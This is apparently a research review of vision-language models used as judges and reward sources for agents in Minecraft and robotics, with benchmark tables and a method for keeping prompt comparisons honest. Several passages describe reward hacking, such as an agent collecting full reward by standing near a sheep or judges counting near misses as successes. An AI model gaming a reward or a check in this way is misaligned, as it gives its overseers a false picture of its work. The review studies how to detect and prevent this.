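Generated descriptions are also used with still images. *What does a platypus look like?* (2023) presents CuPL, in which a language model writes descriptions of each category and CLIP uses them to classify pictures. People still write the question templates given to the language model.

Generated text is more useful for telling categories apart than for judging success. Details such as the bill help distinguish a platypus from a beaver. A detailed description of shearing is likely to mention the sheep, its wool and the shears, but these don't distinguish a finished shearing from a clip that shows only the context.

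Such descriptions may also improve results for reasons largely unrelated to their meaning, since using a longer text or averaging over many texts can itself change the scores. A useful control is to replace the descriptions with an equal number of random word strings of the same length. Adeniji and colleagues tried a similar control with Shakespeare snippets. The snippets matched relevant prompts when the agent practised on the text reward alone, but did much worse when it also had a reward for exploring. Without the first comparison, readers could easily have credited any benefit of practice to the meaning of the prompts.

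### Turning steps into checking programs

A language model can also write code to check each step, which removes the need for an alignment score. In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 an image of the start of a task and one of the goal, and asked it to name the steps and write programs that check for signs of completion. In a grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, one program checks whether the key has disappeared from the image, and another checks whether the door has changed from a square to a narrower rectangle.

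Venuto and colleagues tested each program on two expert attempts and 100 attempts with random actions. A program passed if it found the step completed in both expert attempts and in only a small share of the random ones. Otherwise GPT-4 had to write it again. GPT-4 failed 59 times while writing the 20 programs they list, or about three times per program. It failed most often, 11 times, on the program that had to find an M-shaped block.

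The resulting rewards helped agents learn. In the hardest key-and-door task, agents with the extra rewards succeeded, while agents rewarded only for reaching the goal did not.

The weak point of these tests is that the failures come from an agent acting at random, which rarely gets close to finishing. The tests may therefore miss a program that counts a near miss as a success. Such programs would also be hard to write for Minecraft, because they rely on simple colours, shapes and positions in the image, and a Minecraft agent's view keeps changing. For shearing, a program that counts wool in the inventory is simpler and far more reliable, if the simulator provides that number.

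### How choosing a prompt can inflate the score

A sound search for prompts compares the judge's output with the correct answer, y. If a researcher has no labels and chooses the prompt with the highest alignment score instead, the search finds the text that best matches the recordings, whether or not that text describes the task.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts to shear a sheep. It succeeds in 20 and only stands in front of the sheep in the other 80. Each attempt is represented by its best clip, and the threshold for success is an illustrative similarity of 0.29.

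| Scoring prompt | Failed attempt | Successful attempt | Average of 100 attempts | Attempts counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "shear a sheep" | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.284 | 20 |
| "a player near a sheep" | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.320 | 100 |

The new prompt raises the average score by 0.036 and the reported success rate from 20% to 100% on the same recordings, even though the agent sheared no more sheep. A new threshold wouldn't help, because successes and failures now have equal scores.

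DIRECT doesn't prevent this. With "hunt a sheep" and two prompts about cows as the negative prompts, the context-only clip scored 0.25 for "shear a sheep" and the clip of the finished action scored 0.63. Both clips would score about 0.73 for "a player near a sheep". A search can also inflate the score by replacing "hunt a sheep" with an unrelated negative prompt.

The prompt search is likely to drift toward descriptions of the scene, even if nobody intends it to. Most frames of most attempts show the scene, so a description of it fits more of the data than a description of a brief action.

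If the agent then trains on the new score, it can earn the full reward by standing near the sheep, and the score will stay high throughout.

### Keeping the comparison honest

To separate a change in wording from a change in behaviour, researchers can keep the original prompt as a fixed reference. Let A(p, R) be the average score of recordings R against prompt p. If the prompt changes from p to p′ and the recordings from R to R′, then

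A(p′, R′) − A(p, R) = [A(p′, R′) − A(p, R′)] + [A(p, R′) − A(p, R)].

The first bracket is the effect of rewriting the prompt, measured on the new recordings. The second is the change in score against the fixed text. In the sheep example, R′ and R are the same, so the second bracket is zero and the whole gain of 0.036 comes from the wording. Even a gain against the fixed text does not prove that behaviour improved, because an agent may have learned to exploit weaknesses in that text.

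When labels are available, the search should favour prompts that separate successes from failures, rather than prompts with a high average score. "Shear a sheep" would then rank first, with a difference of 0.02 between successes and failures, compared with zero for the alternative. The final test again needs new recordings, with many near misses among the failures. Researchers should split the data by whole attempts, because neighbouring clips are almost identical and could otherwise end up on both sides of the split.

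If the prompt will supply a reward, the researchers also need new recordings of the agent after training. When Gumbsch and colleagues trained an agent with the original version of their instruction for putting a nut on a peg, the judge's reward rose, but the agent never completed the task. The simulator can measure success at shearing by counting the wool. For a task such as building a house, people who don't know which prompt the agent trained on can judge the new recordings.

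## Judges that answer in text

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still use code to judge an attempt when the simulator exposes its state, and increasingly use a generative judge when it doesn't. Two studies compared such judges directly with contrastive scores. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o predicted players' choices far better than MineCLIP, and Wybitul and colleagues found that it recognised actions better than CLIP and ViCLIP. The best of the newer judges grade finished attempts fairly well, including partly successful ones. They are much worse at following progress from moment to moment, and some of them still count attempts that narrowly fail as successes.

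### Reading the frames and the task together

A contrastive model embeds a clip without using the task prompt, so MineCLIP compares the same 512-number embedding with every prompt. If that embedding doesn't encode whether a sheep was sheared, for example, rewording the prompt can't recover that information.

A generative judge processes the frames and the instruction in one network, so the words "shear a sheep" can influence which details of the frames the network uses. It can also answer separate questions about each step: whether the agent holds shears, whether it uses them, and whether the sheep is bare at the end.

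A judge that answers in text can also follow written rules about partial progress. *D&A* (2026), a zero-shot method for robots, prompts the model to define what the scene would look like if the task were "FULLY and COMPLETELY finished", and then to estimate progress as a percentage for each time step. The prompt includes a statement that a robot can reverse its progress, and its last instruction is to check whether the task is really complete and adjust the percentages if it isn't.

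Researchers can get a number from a generative judge by asking it for a written grade, by reading the probability it assigns to an answer such as "Yes" before it writes anything, or by training extra outputs. Robometer, a reward model for robots, has one output for progress, one for success and one for which of two attempts is better.

### A grade for partial completion

*RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on a scale with a grade for partial completion. Its 800 videos show robots or human hands, and each is paired with an instruction. One annotator graded each video, a second reviewed the grade, and an expert settled it. A 1 means the video is unrelated or the task was not performed, a 3 means partial completion, and a 5 means full and correct completion. The judges' prompt requires the goal to be achieved by the end, "not merely approached", so an agent told to shear a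 sheep should not get a 5 if it only walks up to the sheep and stops.

The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with the human grades for following the instruction.

| Judge | Correlation with human grades | Same grade as humans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJudge-9B | 0.775 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.733 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.709 | 34.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.655 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.461 | 34.7 |
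| VideoCon | 0.055 | 16.4 |
| Random grades | 0.000 | 20.0 |

RoboJudge-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B that Ma and colleagues trained on about 12,000 graded videos. Even this judge gave the human grade only about half the time, but people don't always agree either. In the last of four practice rounds, pairs of annotators gave the same grade in 52.9% of comparisons and were within one grade of each other in 92.1%. (These figures also cover a second scale, for physical realism.)

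The correlations don't show how well the judges recognise partial completion, because Ma and colleagues pool all five grades. A judge could reach a good correlation mostly by separating complete videos from unrelated ones. The videos also came from AI video generators, not agents, and some contain faults that no real recording would have, such as extra hands.

Some errors resemble the context-only case. VideoScore2, a specialised video judge, marked a task as completed although the refrigerator door stayed closed. Qwen3-VL-32B reported a successful placement although the bottle had landed beside the target pad. More frames may not help much with such errors, since GPT-5.5's overall correlation with human judgments was 0.62 at two, four and eight frames per second.

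The errors go in both directions. In *RoboWorM*, Le Thien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe vision-language judges as prone to "optimism bias". On the realism scale, Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B graded 73.3% of the videos higher than people did, but Gemini 3.7 Flash graded 65.5% of them lower.

### Teaching a judge with near misses

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained judges to grade recordings of real robots from 1 to 5. Large collections of robot videos contain mostly successes, so they made failures out of successful recordings. For some, they kept the video and changed the instruction, so that what the robot did was wrong or only nearly right. For others, they cut the video short so that it ended before the robot finished the task.

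This supplies the near-miss comparisons that MineCLIP's training mostly lacked. Like the sheep clip, a cut video shows the approach without the result.

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 recordings with human-checked grades. No model did well on every kind of task. Their two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, came first and fourth, ahead of much larger general-purpose ones. When the 8-billion-parameter model supplied the reward for a real robot, the robot learned better than with rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, though not as well as with rewards from people.

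Lee and colleagues also compared grades with yes-or-no verdicts as rewards on three simulated tasks. Robots that learned from predicted grades did nearly as well as those that learned from the simulator's reward, while those that learned from predicted yes-or-no verdicts did significantly worse. This seems to contradict *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, which recommends a binary reward, but the settings differ. Lee and colleagues gave one reward at the end of each episode, so a robot couldn't collect more by holding a promising pose. They had also trained the judge on labelled episodes of the same tasks.

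In these simulations, more accurate judges usually produced more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83. MineCLIP's two versions did not show this link, but nobody measured their accuracy on the tasks the agents were learning.

### When the wording flips every verdict

*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative judge for a less demanding job. The agents store past experience and train on it repeatedly, and the judge picks out stored clips that seem to show success so that the agents train on those more often. The reward still comes from the simulator.

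One of the tasks takes place in a grid world, where the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal square. Perception-LM-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, receives 32 frames and a question: "Does this clip contain a clear instance of goal satisfaction anywhere in it?" The score is

r = m(Yes) / (m(Yes) + m(No)),

where m(Yes) and m(No) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. A clip counts as a success if r is above 0.5.

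Sharony and colleagues checked these verdicts against the simulator on 2,000 clips from agents at six stages of training. The judge missed only 3 successes but produced 185 false positives. In 90% of the false positives, the agent had made partial progress. It had picked up the key or opened the door in 137 clips and made some other progress in 29. But the question didn't include the goal, so the judge had no information that picking up the key wasn't enough. Asking whether the agent had reached the goal square might have prevented many of these errors.

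The researchers then reworded the question and scored the same clips again. The original prompt also included instructions to answer "No" if no success was visible and not to guess. When they used a shorter version without these instructions, asking whether "a task goal or subgoal" was visibly achieved, the judge labelled all 2,000 clips as successes. When they asked "Does anything important happen in this clip?", it labelled all 2,000 as failures.

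The ranking of the clips hardly changed. Sharony and colleagues measured it with ROC AUC, the share of success-failure pairs in which the success scores higher. It was 0.989 for the original question, 0.983 for the short one and 0.955 for the vague one. However, one of the two reworded questions put all the scores above 0.5 and the other put them all below. Two paraphrases that kept the advice to answer "No" in doubtful cases gave the same verdict as the original question on more than 90% of clips.

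A generative judge has the same weakness as a contrastive score with a fixed threshold, but the weakness is easier to overlook. When researchers ask for a written "Yes" or "No" and take the more probable answer, they implicitly set a threshold of 0.5 on the probability of "Yes". That threshold happened to suit Perception-LM with the original question, but the best thresholds for two other models with the same question were 0.12 and 0.89, and finding them required labelled clips.

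The errors did little harm when the judge was used to choose what to replay. In one test, Sharony and colleagues moved a quarter of the "success" labels to other clips at random, and the trained agents still succeeded every time. When they moved half of the labels, success fell to 40%. Errors matter more when the judge supplies the reward or the final verdict.

### Following progress through an attempt

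A judge that supplies a reward at every step has to score unfinished attempts. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) found that when a model is shown the frames in order and asked what percentage of the task is complete at each one, its estimates often rise regardless of what happens in the video. The paper's method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames first so that the model can't base its estimates on their order.

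*TOPReward* (2026) points out that GVL works much worse with open models than with Google's Gemini, perhaps because open models are bad at writing well-formatted numbers. It therefore reads the model's internal probability, after each successive part of the video, that the task is complete.

Researchers have often tested such methods by checking whether the scores rise during successful demonstrations, but any score that rises with time passes that test. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test, built from 1,117 videos of real robots on 52 tasks, including attempts that stall, fail or undo their own progress. Annotators marked when each part of a task became true and stopped being true. Liang, Lin and colleagues then checked, second by second, whether the scores from each of 27 evaluators moved in the right direction.

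The table shows how some of these models handled falls, the moments when the robot lost progress. "Pair" means the model compared two frames at a time, and "sequence" means it received the frames in order.

| Evaluator | Share of predicted falls that were real (%) | Share of real falls detected (%) | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequence | 73.6 | 24.4 | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, sequence | 69.7 | 23.7 | 35.4 |
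| GPT-6.1 Sol, pair | 32.6 | 35.5 | 34.0 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7 | 42.2 | 24.0 |
| Robometer-4B | 18.1 | 26.3 | 21.4 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.1 | 50.3 | 18.2 |
| RoboReward-4B | 20.9 | 4.4 | 7.2 |

The published accuracies imply that only about one in ten scored changes was a fall. If an evaluator predicted falls at random, about 10% of those predictions would be right, and TOPReward's 11.1% is hardly better. A program that always answered "rising" would be right about 90% of the time, more often than any of the 27 evaluators, but it would detect no falls.

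Grading a whole attempt is evidently a different ability from tracking its progress. RoboReward's five grades are too coarse to reflect most changes in progress, but its final grades are useful. When Liang and colleagues ranked all attempts by RoboReward's final score, the top tenth contained about twice as many complete attempts as a random tenth would. Among attempts at the same task, the one with the highest final score from GPT-6.1 Sol was the most complete at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice.

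Liang and colleagues tested evaluators on two sets of near-miss videos. In one, a robot makes the right movement without the intended effect, such as wiping a table while the stain remains or pressing a switch that doesn't flip. In the other, it moves the wrong object or puts the right one in the wrong place. They counted how many of these failures got a final score at least as high as the median complete attempt at the same task. Few did with GPT-6.1 Sol and Robometer, but half or more did with TOPReward and two other evaluators.

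General-purpose models detected lost progress more often when a robot dropped an object than when it put one in the wrong place. A dropped object looks like a setback in almost any task, but a misplaced one looks like success unless the judge checks the instruction. A model can evidently process the instruction and the frames together without comparing them carefully.

The camera view can also cause errors. None of the evaluators could report that the view showed too little to judge. When the task was out of view, most evaluators that compared pairs of frames still reported progress. This would matter in Minecraft, where an agent can turn away from the sheep.

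### Milestones checked by code and by people

*MineExplorer* avoids the problem in Minecraft by breaking each task into milestones that code can check. Language-model agents wrote the tasks, the scenes and the rules. One rule checks whether the agent has a certain item, and another checks whether it is near a place and facing it. Annotators then watched an agent attempt each task and kept the task only if its scene was good enough, its steps fitted together and every rule matched its step. They kept 813 of the 1,039 tasks.

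Milestones measure partial progress separately from success. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent tested, reached 58.3% of the milestones but completed only 41.1% of the tasks. On tasks with four linked steps, the figures were 53.4% and 12.3%. An average alignment score over the attempt would mix partial progress with success.

For the sheep task, one milestone could be standing near the sheep and facing it, and another having wool in the inventory. The agent that never uses the shears would pass the first and fail the second. When Claude Opus 4.6 passed no milestones, people rated its attempts below 3 out of 5 on average, so the rules broadly agree with human judgement at both ends of the scale.

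The method needs access to the simulator's state, but exact measurements, when available, can be more reliable than a vision-language model. Le Thien and colleagues used the known structure of a robot's joints to detect impossible movements in generated videos. Their measure agreed with human judgments 25.8% better than the strongest vision-language models did, although it tests physical realism rather than task success.

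### What a verdict costs

Generative judges are much larger than MineCLIP and usually process the whole clip for each question, instead of encoding one new frame per step. Sharony and colleagues timed three sizes of Perception-LM on one RTX 4090 graphics card.

| Parameters | Time for a 32-frame clip (seconds) | Peak memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.46 | 3.8 |
| 3 billion | 0.77 | 8.2 |
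| 8 billion | 2.15 | 20.3 |

If the judge read the latest 32 frames at every step of a 200-step episode, the smallest model would need about 92 seconds per episode and the largest about seven minutes. If it read each frame only once, in seven separate clips, the smallest model would need about three seconds, but the agent would get a new score only every 32 steps. Sharony and colleagues used separate clips and ran the judge on its own graphics card while the agent kept training, which slowed training by about 12%. The larger models did not consistently improve what the agents learned.

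Other researchers reduce computation by querying the judge less often. In the experiments in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), RoboReward gives one grade after each episode, and Robometer gives a reward every second step. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) tested reward models on about 10,000 recorded attempts for each of four groups of tasks, but left one model out, partly because running it on every attempt would have taken too long.

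A judge can also label training data in advance. *VICTR* (2026) uses the reward model Robo-Dopamine to label recordings with progress values, then trains another estimator on those labels. This saves human effort, but the estimator may learn Robo-Dopamine's mistakes. In the test by Liang and colleagues, the smallest version of Robo-Dopamine detected 40% of the falls, and only 13.5% of the falls it predicted were real.

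### Where contrastive scores are still used

Contrastive models save the most computation over generative judges when there are many clips and many texts. A contrastive model encodes each clip and each text once, so comparing C clips with T texts takes C + T encodings and some fast multiplication. A generative judge that handles one question at a time needs C × T readings. In the search by Lifshitz and colleagues, MineCLIP compared 10,000 instructions with clips from 1,000 episodes. Even with only one clip per episode, a generative judge would have needed 10 million readings, which would take 53 days on one graphics card at 0.46 seconds each. Contrastive scores are therefore still a natural choice for searching recordings, as long as someone checks that the clips found show the action and not just the scene.

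The driving systems *DriveMind* (2025) and *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) also use CLIP, for the frequent scoring that dense rewards require. Among the robot methods that Liang and colleagues review, VICtoR and CLIP-Motion use CLIP for a narrower purpose, to recognise which stage of a task the robot has reached. This depends less on whether the last action succeeded.

Contrastive scores also serve as baselines, as in *FOUNDER* and *ReWiND* (both 2025). But none of the 27 evaluators in Liang and colleagues' main test is a plain similarity score between a clip and a text, so the test doesn't show how much better the newer judges are than MineCLIP at judging near misses.

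Researchers can also combine the two kinds of judge, as Zhang, Yin and colleagues did with VideoCLIP and GPT-4V. This could also reduce the computation needed to grade large numbers of Minecraft recordings. MineCLIP could first remove the attempts in which no sheep ever appears, and a generative judge could then check the rest for signs of shearing. MineCLIP's threshold would have to be low, and it should apply to the highest-scoring clip of each attempt, not the average score, so that a long search doesn't cause a late success to be rejected.
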